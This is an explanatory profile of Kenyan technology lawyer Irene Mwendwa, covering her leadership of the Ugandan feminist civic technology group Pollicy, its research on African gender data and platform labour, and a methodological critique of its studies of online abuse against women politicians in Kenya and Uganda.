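# Irene Mwendwa: Kenyan technology lawyer and former head of Pollicy

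## Who is Irene Mwendwa, and what is Pollicy?

Irene Mwendwa is a Kenyan lawyer who works on how digital technology affects African women, elections and public life. She is Director of Partnerships and Voice at the African Women's Development Fund (AWDF), which makes grants to women's rights organisations. AWDF had announced her appointment by September 2026. Before that she ran Pollicy, a feminist civic technology organisation in Kampala, Uganda. Civic technology refers to digital tools and data work meant to help citizens understand, influence or use government.

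Mwendwa comes from Machakos, about 63 kilometres south-east of Nairobi, and studied law at Kenyatta University. TechCabal's April 2026 profile, *Irene Mwendwa wants to prove the internet's design is a women's rights issue*, gives the fullest account of how she came to work in technology. Law attracted her as a way to understand order, particularly how strangers who share neither a culture nor a language manage to live together. She later began asking the same question about the internet, where most of the law's usual answers are missing. It has no borders and no clear jurisdiction, so it is unclear who makes it safe and under which rules. She says a government that wants to take a social media company to court may find that the company has no office in the country, and the case then needs data sets, years of patience and a lawyer flown in from the global north.

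In a 2023 podcast from Development Gateway, a non-profit that works on data for development, she introduced herself as "a lawyer by profession". Her published biographies don't include the year of her degree, any employer before Pollicy, or an admission as an advocate, the separate step that lets a Kenyan law graduate appear in court.

Mwendwa calls herself a "tech lawyer" rather than an "activist". She told TechCabal that decision-makers use "activist" to diminish her, because it suggests someone emotional who lacks professional expertise. She says some tech lawyers work on technology and profits and others on technology and infrastructure, while she works on "tech and society", so that people can use technology without coming to harm.

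The label "lawyer" serves more to claim standing than to describe her job. TechCabal describes her work as research, consultations and meetings with women leaders, whose experience of technology she documents and turns into proposals for funding. None of that requires a law degree, and plenty of activists do the same. She doesn't avoid the language of activism elsewhere, and the Open Government Partnership's short biography, *Irene Mwendwa*, describes her as "deeply committed to advocating for a feminist internet". Calling herself a lawyer also leaves in place the ranking she resents, in which an activist's knowledge counts for less. But it is a practical choice for someone who has to persuade officials and companies, and she doesn't oversell it, saying only that the people in the room sometimes understand her point of view.

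### Pollicy

Neema Iyer, a technologist trained in public health, founded Pollicy in Kampala and registered it in 2016. The name combines "opinion polling" and "policymaking", and according to Pollicy's own history, its original mandate was to redesign public service delivery for citizens. The early organisation looked much like a consultancy. Devex's *Pollicy*, an aid-sector directory entry, describes a "social enterprise" that offered advice on how to run public participation, tools for digital data collection and crowdfunding, and research on what works in a given place.

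Pollicy grew quickly. In 2018 it started two networking programmes, Data Club and Data Ladies, and moved from a co-working space into offices with their own civic technology lab. In 2019 it held its first DataFest, a gathering of academics, bloggers, technologists and campaigners, and its staff tripled to over 15. By its own undated count, it has since worked on over 100 projects, run over 200 data events and trained close to 5,000 people. These figures don't show whether public services improved, which is much harder to measure.

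Pollicy's money came from development funders, such as the Dutch organisation Hivos and the German agency GIZ, and from the technology industry. In *Driving Feminist Data For Change*, a profile of Iyer for Forbes Africa, Gangji (2021) wrote that grants from companies and foundations like Facebook and Mozilla made up most of Pollicy's funding. Pollicy therefore depended in part on one of the large platforms it criticises. This doesn't discredit its research, which is often harsh about Facebook, but it is relevant when Pollicy recommends that platforms pay for more of this kind of work.

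On the podcast, Mwendwa said that during her time at Pollicy it tried to reach citizens, elected officials, journalists, ordinary internet users and other civil society groups. In an interview for the International Forum for Democratic Studies' *Forum Q&A* while she was executive director, she explained that Pollicy's staff rewrote technical material on data science and AI in language that people outside the field could follow, and brought it to communities. People who understood how data shaped their lives could then press for better data governance, meaning the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, hold, share and profit from data.

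Pollicy found that public servants and community leaders often had a limited understanding of data and, above all, made little use of gender data, which is broken down by sex or gender or collected to show how women's and men's situations differ. National statistics offices handle such data, but Mwendwa said other agencies mostly work with whatever general figures they receive. Policies based on those figures can miss problems that mainly affect women. Pollicy used training to reach journalists. *The Afrofeminist Power Dynamics of Data Governance for African Women* (2021), a guest article by Pollicy for ICTworks, counts Data Ladies among the African programmes that have made progress in training data scientists and journalists.

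When the podcast's host, Beverley Hatcher-Mbu, asked why this work was called feminist, Mwendwa conceded that nobody had ever defined the word well. She started from the belief that everyone deserves to enjoy the internet. Pollicy had seen old forms of exclusion move onto digital platforms and into new products, she explained, and it wanted the people whom society had traditionally excluded to help shape the remedies and speak about how they used technology. It also aimed to record what African women and girls had already contributed to digital innovation, since the usual story leaves them out. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Pollicy*, an organisational profile, states more briefly that criticism of technology should centre on the experience of the women who work with it and use it daily.

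The feminist label seems to have come after Pollicy was founded. Stanford CCSRE's *Neema Iyer*, a page for a 2021 fellowship, describes Pollicy as "a civic technology organization" that improves how citizens and government deal with each other over public services. The Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*, for a fellowship that began a year later, calls it "a feminist civic technology collective". Much of the change in between came through Iyer's own research.

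### Neema Iyer and *Afrofeminist Data Futures*

Iyer holds a master's degree in public health from Emory University, where she studied epidemiology and statistics. GenderIT's *Neema Iyer* records that she then worked on large mobile phone projects across Africa for the companies TTC Mobile and Viamo. Gangji reports that she took a job in Uganda's technology sector under founders who were mostly white men from the West, and that she came to want a new approach centred on gender. Iyer told Gangji that the systems came from Silicon Valley and that she did not feel their designers had African women in mind as users. She argued that without gender data, nobody can build platforms, policies or programmes that take African women's needs into account. Her reasoning is similar to that of epidemiologists, who routinely break figures down by group to see who is at risk.

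Iyer was a fellow at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab in 2021, with a project on data governance in Africa. In 2022 she joined Mozilla's first group of senior fellows in "trustworthy AI" and studied online violence against women in Kenya, Uganda, South Africa and Senegal, and the laws and complaint procedures meant to protect them. Pollicy completed that project under another Mozilla fellow, Amber Sinha. Iyer also sat on Facebook's advisory board on women's safety.

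*Afrofeminist Data Futures* (Iyer, Chair and Achieng, 2021), published in March 2021, is the study that matters most for Mwendwa's later work. It examines how feminist movements in Africa collect, share and use data, what gets in their way, and what social media companies could do about it. Afro-feminist thought draws on African feminism and treats gender together with colonial history, race and class. A researcher who applies it to data asks who profits from a data set as well as who is missing from it.

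The researchers began by mapping over 120 feminist organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, using online searches, their own contacts and an advisory board of five feminist groups. They held 20 in-depth interviews in English, French and Portuguese, and then took what they had learned into four online focus groups. In ICTworks, Pollicy put the total at over 40 women from 20 countries, who led grassroots movements, civil society organisations, academic institutions and small businesses. (On the podcast Mwendwa spoke of a 2021 study with over 200 participants. Either she had other research in mind or the figure is a slip, because it does not fit this one.)

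A sample of this kind is good for finding problems that a standard survey would never cover, but it cannot establish how common they are across a continent. It also skews towards women with an organisation's support and a working internet connection. One participant acknowledged this, calling internet access "a bit bourgeois" and saying that those on the call were privileged to be there.

Iyer and colleagues use "gender data" more strictly than most people do. They call figures that simply report men and women separately "sex-disaggregated" data. Gender data also take account of the stereotypes and social pressures that shaped the figures, including how researchers designed the study and chose the sample. In their example, a police force may report fewer sexual assaults because officers dismiss women's complaints and send them home. Splitting the total by sex would not reveal that. They reserve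 "feminist data" for work that sets out to expose the causes of inequality and treats the people under study as experts on their own lives.

Often data isn't even broken down by sex. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2019 review of national databases in 15 African countries by the research group Data2X, which found sex-disaggregated figures for only 52 percent of the indicators relevant to gender. Sometimes the data exists but nobody releases it. A focus group participant pointed out that telecom companies make customers state their sex when they register a SIM card, yet tell researchers who ask for a breakdown that they have none. "They do have it," she said, and suspected that it was badly coded or that the companies were not interested.

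Even existing data can be inaccessible. Large household surveys are run only every four or five years, usually when foreign donors pay for them. Government offices require so much procedure that one organisation found it quicker to collect its own figures. Civil society groups withhold data from each other because they compete for the same grants. Language is another barrier. A respondent from Tanzania said that the World Health Organization and UN Women never publish their figures on the country in Swahili. Groups in French- and Portuguese-speaking countries were worse off than those in English-speaking ones. An Angolan respondent who searched Google on almost any subject got Brazilian sites. Many movements that gathered their own data had nobody who could clean or analyse it.

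Respondents sharply criticized funders for wanting numbers, preferably large ones, from groups that have neither the staff nor the access to produce them. They said funders also tend to regard stories and case studies as weak evidence. One respondent objected to the demand itself, saying that even one woman's death from an unsafe abortion is already an issue for a feminist. Her moral point is fair, but a ministry dividing a budget still has to know how many women need a service and where they live. Other respondents complained that officials dismissed their advocacy because they had no figures. The study recommends combining statistics with testimony and funding both.

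Every movement in the study used social media to organise, and in countries where the authorities disapprove of public meetings it was sometimes the only place to meet. But data from the platforms would not fully make up for the shortage, because it leaves out many of the women whom the movements most want to reach. Iyer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the gap between men's and women's use of mobile internet in sub-Saharan Africa was 37 percent in 2019. Respondents also distrusted the companies. Some described "shadowbanning", in which a platform hides a user's posts without telling her, and the researchers add that YouTube had blocked the live stream of their partners' discussion about online violence.

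A trans activist told the researchers that her movement needed data to "be accepted in society", since a government can deny that a group exists for as long as nobody counts it. But a record that makes a group visible to a health ministry also makes it visible to the police. The study calls this the "paradox of exposure", a term from the American scholars Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. More data cannot settle this conflict, because whether being counted helps or hurts depends on who holds the record and what the law lets them do with it. Any argument for gender data therefore has to address data governance.

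The researchers found little legal protection for personal data. Of 55 African states, 28 had a data protection law in early 2021, and only 15 of those had set up an authority to enforce it. Uganda's national information technology authority found that SafeBoda, a ride-hailing company, had disclosed customers' names, phone numbers and email addresses to an American firm. In an earlier Pollicy survey of 3,306 women in five countries, 95 percent of the Ugandan respondents knew of no law or policy that protected them online.

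Iyer and colleagues wanted governments to set up independent data centres that answer to citizens and publish data anyone can check. They asked funders to pay for training and feminist research, and platforms to hire moderators who know local languages and cultures. They also wanted African women to have full control over their personal data. That conflicts with the call for open data unless someone decides what stays private, which the study largely leaves to future rules. Citing research that Iyer had commissioned, Mwendwa argued on the podcast that companies use data from Africa to solve problems in the global north, when it should first improve life in the places it came from.

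## How did she come to lead Pollicy, and where did she go next?

Mwendwa was Pollicy's programme manager for feminist movement building and advocacy before she rose to lead the organisation. Awino and Mujesia, writing for the Kenyan internet policy network KICTANet, describe a workshop she moderated on 5 October 2022, two months after Kenya's general election. Pollicy held it with CREAW Kenya, a women's rights organisation, to discuss how online abuse affects women in politics.

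Betty Kirui Murgor and Fatuma Namatsi, who had both sought seats in parliament, took part. Murgor, who has albinism, spoke of sustained attacks in her own campaign's WhatsApp group. Software that detects hate speech works mostly in English, so the participants split into groups and wrote down insults in local languages that they had seen used against women candidates. They also wanted an advocacy plan and a road map for the next session of the UN Commission on the Status of Women.

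By the following April she was Pollicy's director of strategic initiatives and feminist movement building. The Transform Africa Summit, a technology conference, lists her under that title on a data governance panel on Thursday 27 April. The listing doesn't give the year, but 27 April fell on a Thursday in 2023.

### The handover from Iyer

Pollicy was already looking for a new head by then. Great Uganda Jobs posted *Executive Director job at Pollicy* (2023) on 15 March with a deadline of 29 March, although Pollicy said it would accept applications on a rolling basis.

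According to Pollicy's *We're Hiring*, the new director would carry out the strategy, supervise research and programmes, raise money, review every employee's performance and keep the organisation's taxes and audits in order. Staff worked Monday to Thursday. Applicants needed at least ten years in research or programme management, five of them in a senior post, and a record of managing teams in a feminist organisation.

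Mwendwa was not an obvious fit for the advertised role. Pollicy asked for a degree in computer science, statistics, research methods, sociology, communications or a related field, and did not list law. It preferred a candidate in Uganda but would accept one from elsewhere in East Africa. Her published biographies name no employer before Pollicy, so it isn't possible to tell whether she had the ten years of experience it asked for. But Pollicy also wanted deep knowledge of African technology regulation, which suits a lawyer in this field, and she already knew the organisation from the inside.

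Mwendwa took over Pollicy on 1 August 2023. Iyer (2023) announced the appointment the next day in *Reflecting on My Journey as Founder and Leader*, during what she called her last week in the job. She praised Mwendwa's leadership, feminist background and commercial strengths. Iyer wrote that Mwendwa's network had "opened doors to new markets", and that she knew how to build partnerships and understood how funders work. Iyer also saw Mwendwa's knowledge of Kenya as an advantage because she considered the country a "frontier market" for digital and data work.

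The emphasis on money makes sense given what Iyer wrote about fundraising. Many donors liked Pollicy's ideas, she said, but still worked within traditional systems that newcomers find hard to enter. In July, Pollicy had held a round table with funders to argue for more spending on feminist technology. Iyer was handing over an organisation that needed continued funding for its research department and continent-wide programme of events.

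Mwendwa was not Pollicy's first director outside Uganda. Iyer had not lived there since early 2019 and had run Pollicy remotely, with an office in Kampala for the Ugandan staff. After stepping down, Iyer stayed on as an adviser and kept her seat on the board, so she was one of the people Mwendwa reported to. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Parliamentary Track* (2025) still lists Iyer as Pollicy's "founder and advisor".

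The Dubai Future Forum, a gathering of futurists, also lists Mwendwa under her new title, executive director, on its speaker page for 27 and 28 November. The page gives no year, but it was online by July 2024, so it must refer to 2023. One of her sessions was about whether technology is the "master or multiplier" of human creativity.

### What Pollicy did under her

Mwendwa described Pollicy's work to the magazine Development and Cooperation in the first half of 2025. In *Data literacy is about building informed, active citizens*, Kaplan asked her about disinformation and AI, and she illustrated most of her answers with Pollicy projects, some of which began before she became director. Her colleague Maureen Kasuku contributed to the interview.

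Digital SafeTea is the clearest case, because Iyer's farewell post already lists it among her favourite past projects. It is a choose-your-own-adventure browser game in which players follow three characters from different African settings, choose how to respond to an online threat and learn basic digital safety. Iyer worked on the stories and artwork, and the game came out in several languages. Mwendwa called it a card game in the interview, but she was probably thinking of *Where is my data?*, a card game about privacy and security that Pollicy (2026) lists separately in a retrospective.

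Mwendwa said such games make the subject accessible, especially to young people and community groups. A browser game costs little to distribute, but it only reaches people who are online. It also leaves users responsible for their own safety, although much of Pollicy's criticism is about what platforms fail to do.

The Afrofeminist Internet Scorecard let women from seven African countries, as well as LGBTQ+ communities, rate how digital platforms treat them. Individual complaints about a platform are usually scattered and easy to dismiss, and a common rating makes them comparable. Mwendwa told Kaplan that the scorecard had led to "real policy conversations" in countries such as Uganda and Kenya, but she named no law or company practice that had changed as a result. She gave no date for the scorecard, so it may also predate her tenure.

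She was also proud of the Voice Data Literacy Training Program, a free course for young people. Learners collect, manage and analyse real data sets, chart them in Microsoft Excel or Google Sheets, and present their findings in policy briefs for decision-makers. The interview doesn't include the course's start date or the number of people who finished it, but Pollicy had been training people in data work for years before she took over.

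Pollicy's part in the Africa Data Governance Knowledge Hub is less clear. Mwendwa cited the hub as a resource that communities had helped to create, and used Pollicy's work as her example of that approach. But *A Giant Leap for Africa* (2022), a press release in The Guardian Nigeria, announces that the Senegalese campaigning firm Niyel and its partners launched an "Africa Data Governance Hub" on 8 September 2022, eleven months before Mwendwa became director. The release doesn't name Pollicy among the partners. If this is the hub she meant, as seems likely, Pollicy was at most a contributor. The hub's site offers online courses, policy briefs and a directory of people and organisations, in English and French.

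Pollicy's work with women politicians had also begun before the handover. In August 2023, Iyer described a programme on their digital resilience, probably VOTE: Women, as "ongoing". Pollicy's *Her Voice, Her Africa* comes from the closing meeting of VOTE: Women, where staff interviewed women from Senegal, Uganda and Tanzania about politics and technology. DataFest was also already established, and Pollicy continued it under Mwendwa. The 2024 edition was about using data and technology for "Africa's transformation".

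#### The data governance project

One large project did start under Mwendwa. Pollicy's *Afro-Feminist Data Governance Project* (2025) describes an 18-month effort, from August 2024 to February 2026, to bring gender into African countries' data policies. The African Union adopted a Data Policy Framework in 2022, but its member states still have to turn the framework's common principles into national laws and policies. Pollicy thought that private companies dominated the discussion of how to do this, and that few women or ordinary citizens had a say in it.

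Pollicy planned to write a training curriculum and a model handbook for officials who draft policy, and to build a network of African women policymakers in the field. It also planned to pilot an Afro-feminist Data Governance Scorecard in three countries. This is separate from the similarly named Internet Scorecard, which covers how platforms treat their users. Pollicy lists the Africa Data Governance Hub as a partner outside the project's consortium, which suggests that Pollicy did not create the hub.

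The European Union and five of its members (Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France and Germany) funded the project, and the German agency GIZ coordinated the work. Relying on European governments is a little awkward for a project about African control of African data. But the framework it promotes is the African Union's own, and African governments rarely fund this sort of work by civil society groups.

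#### The Fair Digital Kazi manifesto

Pollicy's most political text of these years came from its work on digital labour. *Beyond The Hustle* explains that many young people in countries like Kenya and Uganda now try to earn a living through digital platforms. They work as drivers, couriers, freelancers, content moderators or data labellers, who tag text, images or video so that companies can train AI systems on them. The platforms promise flexibility, but many workers are vulnerable to exploitation. Women also face harassment and bias at work, on top of the unpaid work they do at home.

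On 27 February 2025 Pollicy brought platform workers, labour organisers and activists together at the East African Data Governance Conference in Nairobi. Pollicy published the resulting manifesto, *Fair Digital Kazi* (2025), on 1 May, International Labour Day. Its central complaint is that companies classify most of these workers as independent contractors while keeping clear control over what they do, so the workers lose the protection that employees have. Content moderators reported having no physical contract. Others described unexplained pay rates, delays in currency exchange, and lower wages than expatriates in similar roles.

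The manifesto calls on governments to cover platform workers in their labour laws, with rights to social protection, fair wages and collective bargaining. Its other demands include telling workers what data the software uses to assign jobs and set pay, and letting them appeal to a human being if it suspends or downgrades their account. Under the manifesto, governments would require regular audits of the algorithms, and platforms would publish reports on how they work. Workers could also refuse any tracking that the job doesn't need without risking their income.

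These demands are specific enough to put into a law, unlike those in most manifestos. The timing was also sensible, because the manifesto backed a binding convention shortly before the International Labour Organization's first formal discussion of standards for platform work in June 2025. The manifesto is much weaker on how to achieve its demands. Its "Enforcement" section only calls on policymakers, unions, workers and civil society to adopt the text. It also doesn't give the number of workers who attended the Nairobi meeting, so a ministry or a company could fairly ask whom it represents.

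#### Advising and speaking

Kaplan writes that Mwendwa advised governments, civil society groups and multilateral organisations on digital inclusion, elections and technology policy, but names none of them. As executive director, she discussed gender data and the safety of women politicians with Natasha Kimani on Chartable's undated podcast *Participation*, and said she looked forward to an internet "built by Africans".

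The organisers of the Hamburg Sustainability Conference invited her to speak there in June 2025. Delegates were due to adopt a declaration on responsible AI, which the UN Development Programme and Germany's development ministry had launched. She told Kaplan beforehand that the declaration's values fitted Pollicy's, but that such declarations "only matter if they actually lead to change on the ground". She wanted the Global South at the centre of rulemaking and some accountability for past data exploitation. Her attendance is unconfirmed.

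### Leaving Pollicy

The first sign that her position had changed is on the last page of the Kazi manifesto, where Pollicy invites readers to contact "our Chief of Sustainability, Irene Mwendwa". She is still described as executive director in Kaplan's interview, from about the same time. She may have held both titles for a while, but more likely she had given up the directorship by 1 May 2025, or was about to, and the magazine used an older biography, since the head of an organisation seldom signs with a lesser title. At non-profits, "sustainability" often means long-term funding, which would match the skills Iyer had praised.

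Her departure from Pollicy has no public date. The University of Cape Town (2025) announced an online conversation on 13 November 2025 between Mwendwa and the feminist scholar Ololade Faniyi about what African feminist thought could bring to AI and data governance. The announcement listed several current posts for Faniyi but described Mwendwa only as a lawyer and "tech policy advocate". That description fits someone between jobs, but it doesn't prove she had left Pollicy.

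When TechCabal profiled her on 8 April 2026, Mwendwa was studying and writing about how platforms deal with governments in Africa, and whether communities could build their own technologies. She was also putting together a portfolio on women political leaders and their role in making technology and data policy. The profile doesn't mention Pollicy, and it is unclear who employed her by then. She told TechCabal that project ideas usually came from the communities she met, and that her part was to "help them frame it better".

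It is also unclear who succeeded her, as Pollicy's April 2026 retrospective names no director. Some profiles are out of date. In July 2026, the Open Government Partnership still presented her as Pollicy's executive director.

### The African Women's Development Fund

AWDF welcomed Mwendwa as its Director of Partnerships and Voice in an undated announcement that was online by 2 September 2026 and gives no starting date. She probably joined in the middle of the year, since TechCabal's April profile doesn't mention AWDF.

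AWDF raises the money for its grants from donors. Most of it goes to groups in Africa, and one initiative also supports some in the Middle East. According to the fund's advertisement for the post, its grants total about 100 million US dollars over 24 years, or a little over 4 million a year. Its support has, for example, enabled more than 25 African feminist partners to attend the 2025 session of the UN Commission on the Status of Women. Its 2023–2033 strategy, Lemlem, concentrates on strengthening such groups.

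Mwendwa's post is mainly about funding. According to the AWDF advertisement, the director reports to the chief executive, leads relations with donors and allies, and manages a small team responsible for fundraising, partnerships, advocacy and communications. She also represents the fund in public and sits on its executive leadership team. A separate director runs the programmes. Mwendwa has gone from heading a small organisation to being one of several leaders at a fund, and her new job is close to the part of her work that Iyer valued most.

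Mwendwa now also works for a funder, and the women in *Afrofeminist Data Futures* had criticised funders' demands. AWDF has to satisfy its own donors before it can pay those groups, and she is now responsible for the donors. She told AWDF that she wanted to connect movements, funders and allies "in ways that shift power", so that African women could set the agenda.

The fund had addressed her subject before she joined, although the advertisement doesn't mention technology. In December 2025, AWDF held its *Webinar on Ending Technology Facilitated Sexual Violence, Feminist Perspectives and Approaches* (2025) as part of an annual campaign against gender-based violence, which focused that year on digital abuse.

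## What did her research find about online abuse of women in politics?

Mwendwa co-wrote two Pollicy studies of online violence against women in politics, meaning abuse, threats, sexual harassment or disinformation aimed at women candidates and officeholders. *Amplified Abuse* (Kakande, Achieng and colleagues, 2021) covered Uganda's January 2021 general election, and *Byte Bullies* (Kakande, Nyamwire and colleagues, 2023) covered Kenya's in August 2022. Both found that women candidates received sexual abuse more often than men did, in Kenya by a very wide margin. Neither shows that abuse caused women to lose their seats, although Pollicy has presented some of the Kenyan figures as if they showed this.

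The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, backed both studies. Mwendwa is the last of six named authors on the Ugandan report and the last of four on the Kenyan one. Neither report lists each author's contribution, so crediting the findings to the whole team is safest.

### How the Kenyan study worked

The researchers took candidates' names from the official list in the Kenya Gazette of 1 July 2022 and searched for their accounts on Facebook and Twitter (now X). They checked posts, pictures and profile descriptions to confirm that each account belonged to a politician or to someone working with one. They found more accounts among the followers of political parties, newspapers, television stations and government bodies.

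This produced 268 accounts. Pollicy's online dashboard for the study lists them as 268 candidates, but the researchers sometimes included several pages for one politician, and the same person could appear on both platforms. The report also says the researchers divided the accounts equally between women and men, but its chart shows 121 women's accounts (70 on Facebook and 51 on Twitter) and 147 men's (79 and 68).

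The sample was small and not random. UNDP (2022), the UN's development agency, counted 4,613 candidates on Facebook and 1,146 on Twitter, so the study covered at most about 3 percent of those on Facebook and 10 percent of those on Twitter. Searching by name and through the followers of large institutions probably favours well-known candidates, who attract more comments of every kind. The study's percentages therefore describe only the accounts it sampled. Global Voices (2024) generalised the finding in *How gendered disinformation on social media harms Kenyan women seeking political office*, reporting that two out of five women candidates had experienced sexual harassment on X, although the figure came from 51 accounts.

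The team collected comments and replies posted between 9 July and 9 September 2022, a month either side of the vote. It used Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data from the company, and collected the Facebook data with Instant Data Scraper, a tool that copies text from web pages.

The researchers then took a list of abusive terms, in English and Swahili, from the October 2022 workshop that Mwendwa moderated. By then the last comment in the data set was almost a month old. The participants could look back on slang from the whole campaign, but the list came too late to help moderate abuse during it. Because the participants had concentrated on insults against women, the list was probably better at catching abuse of women than abuse of men.

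Finally, a machine learning model sorted the comments into categories such as trolling, sexual violence and insults. The Kenyan report barely describes this step, but Kakande and colleagues explain it well for Uganda. They first tried sentiment analysis, which scores a text as positive, neutral or negative. The software worked only in English, so the 157,822 comments it classed as neutral included abuse in Ugandan languages. Research assistants therefore labelled half the data by hand, and a model trained on their labels classified the rest. The researchers acknowledged that the labelling was subjective.

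Neither report states how accurate its model was, and Pollicy's dashboard, which offers the Kenyan model for visitors to try, gives no accuracy figure. This is a serious omission because a model that misses Swahili insults would understate the abuse, and one that flags friendly banter would overstate it. The usual check is to compare a model's labels with human labels on comments that were not used to train it, and the researchers should have done this separately for each language.

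### What the researchers counted in Kenya

On Facebook, 39 of the 70 women's accounts (55.7 percent) received at least one form of abuse, compared with 28 of the 79 men's accounts (35.4 percent). Even if the researchers had picked the accounts at random, the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 36 percentage points because the groups are so small. The table shows the share of accounts that received each form of abuse.

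| Form of abuse | Women, Facebook | Men, Facebook | Women, Twitter | Men, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual violence | 25.7% | 1.3% | 43.1% | 1.5% |
| Insults and hate speech | 21.4% | 13.9% | 58.8% | 22.1% |
| Disinformation | 32.9% | 20.3% | 45.1% | 23.5% |
| Trolling | 45.7% | 27.8% | 62.8% | 60.3% |

The most striking figures are for sexual violence, which work out to 18 women's accounts and one man's on Facebook, and 22 women's and one man's on Twitter. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the definition might explain some of it. In Uganda the category included comments about a person's gender as well as about sexual acts and anatomy, and the Kenyan team used a similar scheme. A remark that a woman should not be governor could therefore count as sexual violence, and men rarely hear the equivalent. I would still expect a large gap under a narrower definition, because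 the women the researchers interviewed described the same thing.

Trolling is the weakest category. On Twitter, it affected women and men almost equally. The Ugandan team used it for all negative comments that fit no other category, and gave the example "You've totally lost relevance", a criticism most politicians face at some point. Trolling was also the most common form of abuse on Facebook, so the 55.7 percent probably includes some ordinary rudeness.

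The study's disinformation category has a similar problem. Many hostile replies to Anne Waiguru, one of the two women the study identifies as the main targets, accused her of corruption over a scandal at the National Youth Service. The researchers count words such as "corruption" and "billions" as disinformation but don't show which accusations were false, and voters are entitled to ask about public money. The case of the other main target, Martha Karua, is much clearer. She was the running mate of the presidential candidate Raila Odinga, and commenters attacked her looks, age and marital status.

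These percentages also count an account with one abusive comment the same as an account with thousands, which hides how unevenly comments were spread. The researchers' map of Twitter replies shows that four women drew far more replies than the others.

Women used the platforms somewhat less than men. On Facebook, 80 percent of women's accounts were active at least once a week, compared with 93.8 percent of men's. (The report's summary describes this as use "at least once during 2022", which doesn't match the chart.) On Twitter, the figures were 51 percent for women and 56 percent for men.

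### What the women said

The team also questioned 29 elected women politicians, 13 in interviews and 16 through an online form. Twenty-seven had experienced online abuse. Younger women said people accused them of trading sex for advancement, while older women were told they were out of touch.

The women said most harassment took place in local WhatsApp and Facebook groups. The researchers collected comments on candidates' accounts and could not see private groups, so their counts probably miss much of the abuse that mattered most to these women.

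Ten women said that some of the abuse had moved offline. In one case, a politician's husband saw doctored sexual images of her, beat her and divorced her. Another woman said attackers ambushed her and shot her driver in the hand. Seven women had cut back on social media during their campaigns, especially on announcing where they would appear. This puts a candidate at a direct political disadvantage, because she will reach fewer voters if she can't publicise her rallies.

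Only four had found out who their attackers were. The police arrested those people, but the women said nobody followed up the cases. Just three of the 29 had ever received digital safety training.

The recommendations deal mostly with the law. Kakande and colleagues wanted Kenya to define online violence in its Political Parties Act and let the Political Parties Disputes Tribunal hear complaints about it. They also wanted changes to the 2018 cybercrime law and training for police and prosecutors, but warned governments against using the issue as an excuse to restrict free expression. Using the tribunal is sensible because some of the women had faced harassment from their own parties, which are easier to identify than anonymous accounts, though it would do little about abuse from those accounts.

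### How Uganda compares

Because of the pandemic, Ugandan officials told candidates to campaign through broadcasting and social media instead of large rallies. NDI expected this to increase online abuse. The government then shut down the internet for five days around the vote.

Kakande and colleagues calculated that they needed 336 candidates for a representative sample but found only 152 usable accounts, half of them women's. They added 50 accounts of journalists, influencers and ministers. So few women standing for parliament were active online that the team filled the gap with candidates for mayor and local councils. These candidates attract less attention, which probably lowered the women's figures.

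The Ugandan study found that the abuse of women and men differed more in kind than in amount. Sexual violence appeared on 18 percent of women's accounts and 8 percent of men's. Women received more trolling (50 percent against 41) and slightly more body shaming, while men received more insults and hate speech (38 percent against 34) and far more satire (43 percent against 27). Commenters tended to attack men for their politics and women for their bodies and private lives. For example, people circulated an old video about the marriage of Nancy Kalembe, the only woman running for president, to discredit her as a divorcee.

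The Kenyan and Ugandan studies probably measured sexual abuse differently, so their figures don't show that it was much worse in Kenya. With both platforms combined, about 33 percent of the Kenyan women's accounts received it, nearly twice the Ugandan figure. But only about 1 percent of the Kenyan men's accounts did, compared with 8 percent in Uganda, and Kenyan commenters are unlikely to be so much kinder to men. An earlier NDI study, which *Byte Bullies* cites, found online violence on Twitter against 3.6 percent of politically active Kenyan women. Figures this far apart mostly reflect differences in method and can't establish a trend.

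The gap in Facebook use did not recur either. In Uganda, 68 percent of women's accounts were active at least weekly, compared with 50 percent of men's.

### Did abuse cost women the election?

According to Pollicy's short summary of the Kenyan study, 72.7 percent of the women who lost experienced disinformation, 60 percent insults and hate speech, 75 percent sexual harassment and 77.4 percent trolling. The full report and the dashboard give the same figures. Taken literally, they suggest that losing candidates suffered very high rates of abuse.

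Pollicy reversed the percentages in the chart behind these figures. The chart takes the women's Facebook accounts that received each form of abuse and splits them by election result, so 72.7 percent of the women who faced disinformation lost and 27.3 percent won. The arithmetic confirms this reading, since fifteen women's accounts received insults and hate speech, and nine losers out of fifteen is exactly 60 percent.

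These figures may not show any link between abuse and losing, because most candidates lose anyway. UNDP's figures imply that almost 16,000 people stood in Kenya in 2022, for far fewer seats. If about three-quarters of all the women in the sample lost, then abused women did no worse than the rest. The researchers don't give that share, so readers can't tell from the report whether abused women lost more often. They make the same mistake with age, where the percentages describe the abused accounts and not the risk to women in each age group.

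Their other results suggest that abuse was not linked to election outcomes. They found no association on Twitter, and in Uganda they found no significant difference between women who won and women who lost. Abuse could still have caused particular women to lose. One woman, for instance, lost a parliamentary race after intimate pictures of her spread on Facebook and WhatsApp. Testing this would require many more candidates and a way to account for their party, money and how well known they were.

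### Losing access to the data

Such a test has become harder to run. On the Development Gateway podcast in 2023, Mwendwa said that Pollicy had been able to scrape several platforms after Uganda's 2021 election but could no longer scrape any of them, even for public-interest research. She said the companies kept changing the rules without considering the public interest.

The researchers already had trouble getting data in 2021, when they could not access CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public Facebook posts, and had to copy comments more manually. Twitter's API still supplied data for the Kenyan study, so Pollicy must have lost that access within about a year of the 2022 election.

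Without the comments, researchers can still interview politicians, but they can't count abuse or check a company's claims about its own moderation. If the restrictions remain when Kenya votes again in August 2027, nobody outside the companies will be able to repeat the study and find out whether anything has improved. A fair objection to scraping is that it also collects the words of thousands of people who never agreed to take part. *Afrofeminist Data Futures* called for African women to control their own data, and that should include the women who comment on politicians' pages. Giving vetted researchers access under strict privacy rules would be better than either open scraping or no access.

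### Her argument about the platforms

By 2026 Mwendwa was talking less about individual abusers and more about the companies that run the platforms. She argued in the TechCabal profile that platforms reward engagement, and that polarising posts and attacks get more of it. An attack on a woman leader harms her, but the replies and shares it draws let the platform show more adverts.

Companies do have this incentive, but she offered no evidence of how much money they make this way. Abuse can also cost them money if it drives away users or advertisers. Her own studies give the argument only limited support. In both countries, the more active women received more abuse, as one would expect if attention attracts attackers, but the researchers did not measure how the platforms ranked posts or what they earned from them.

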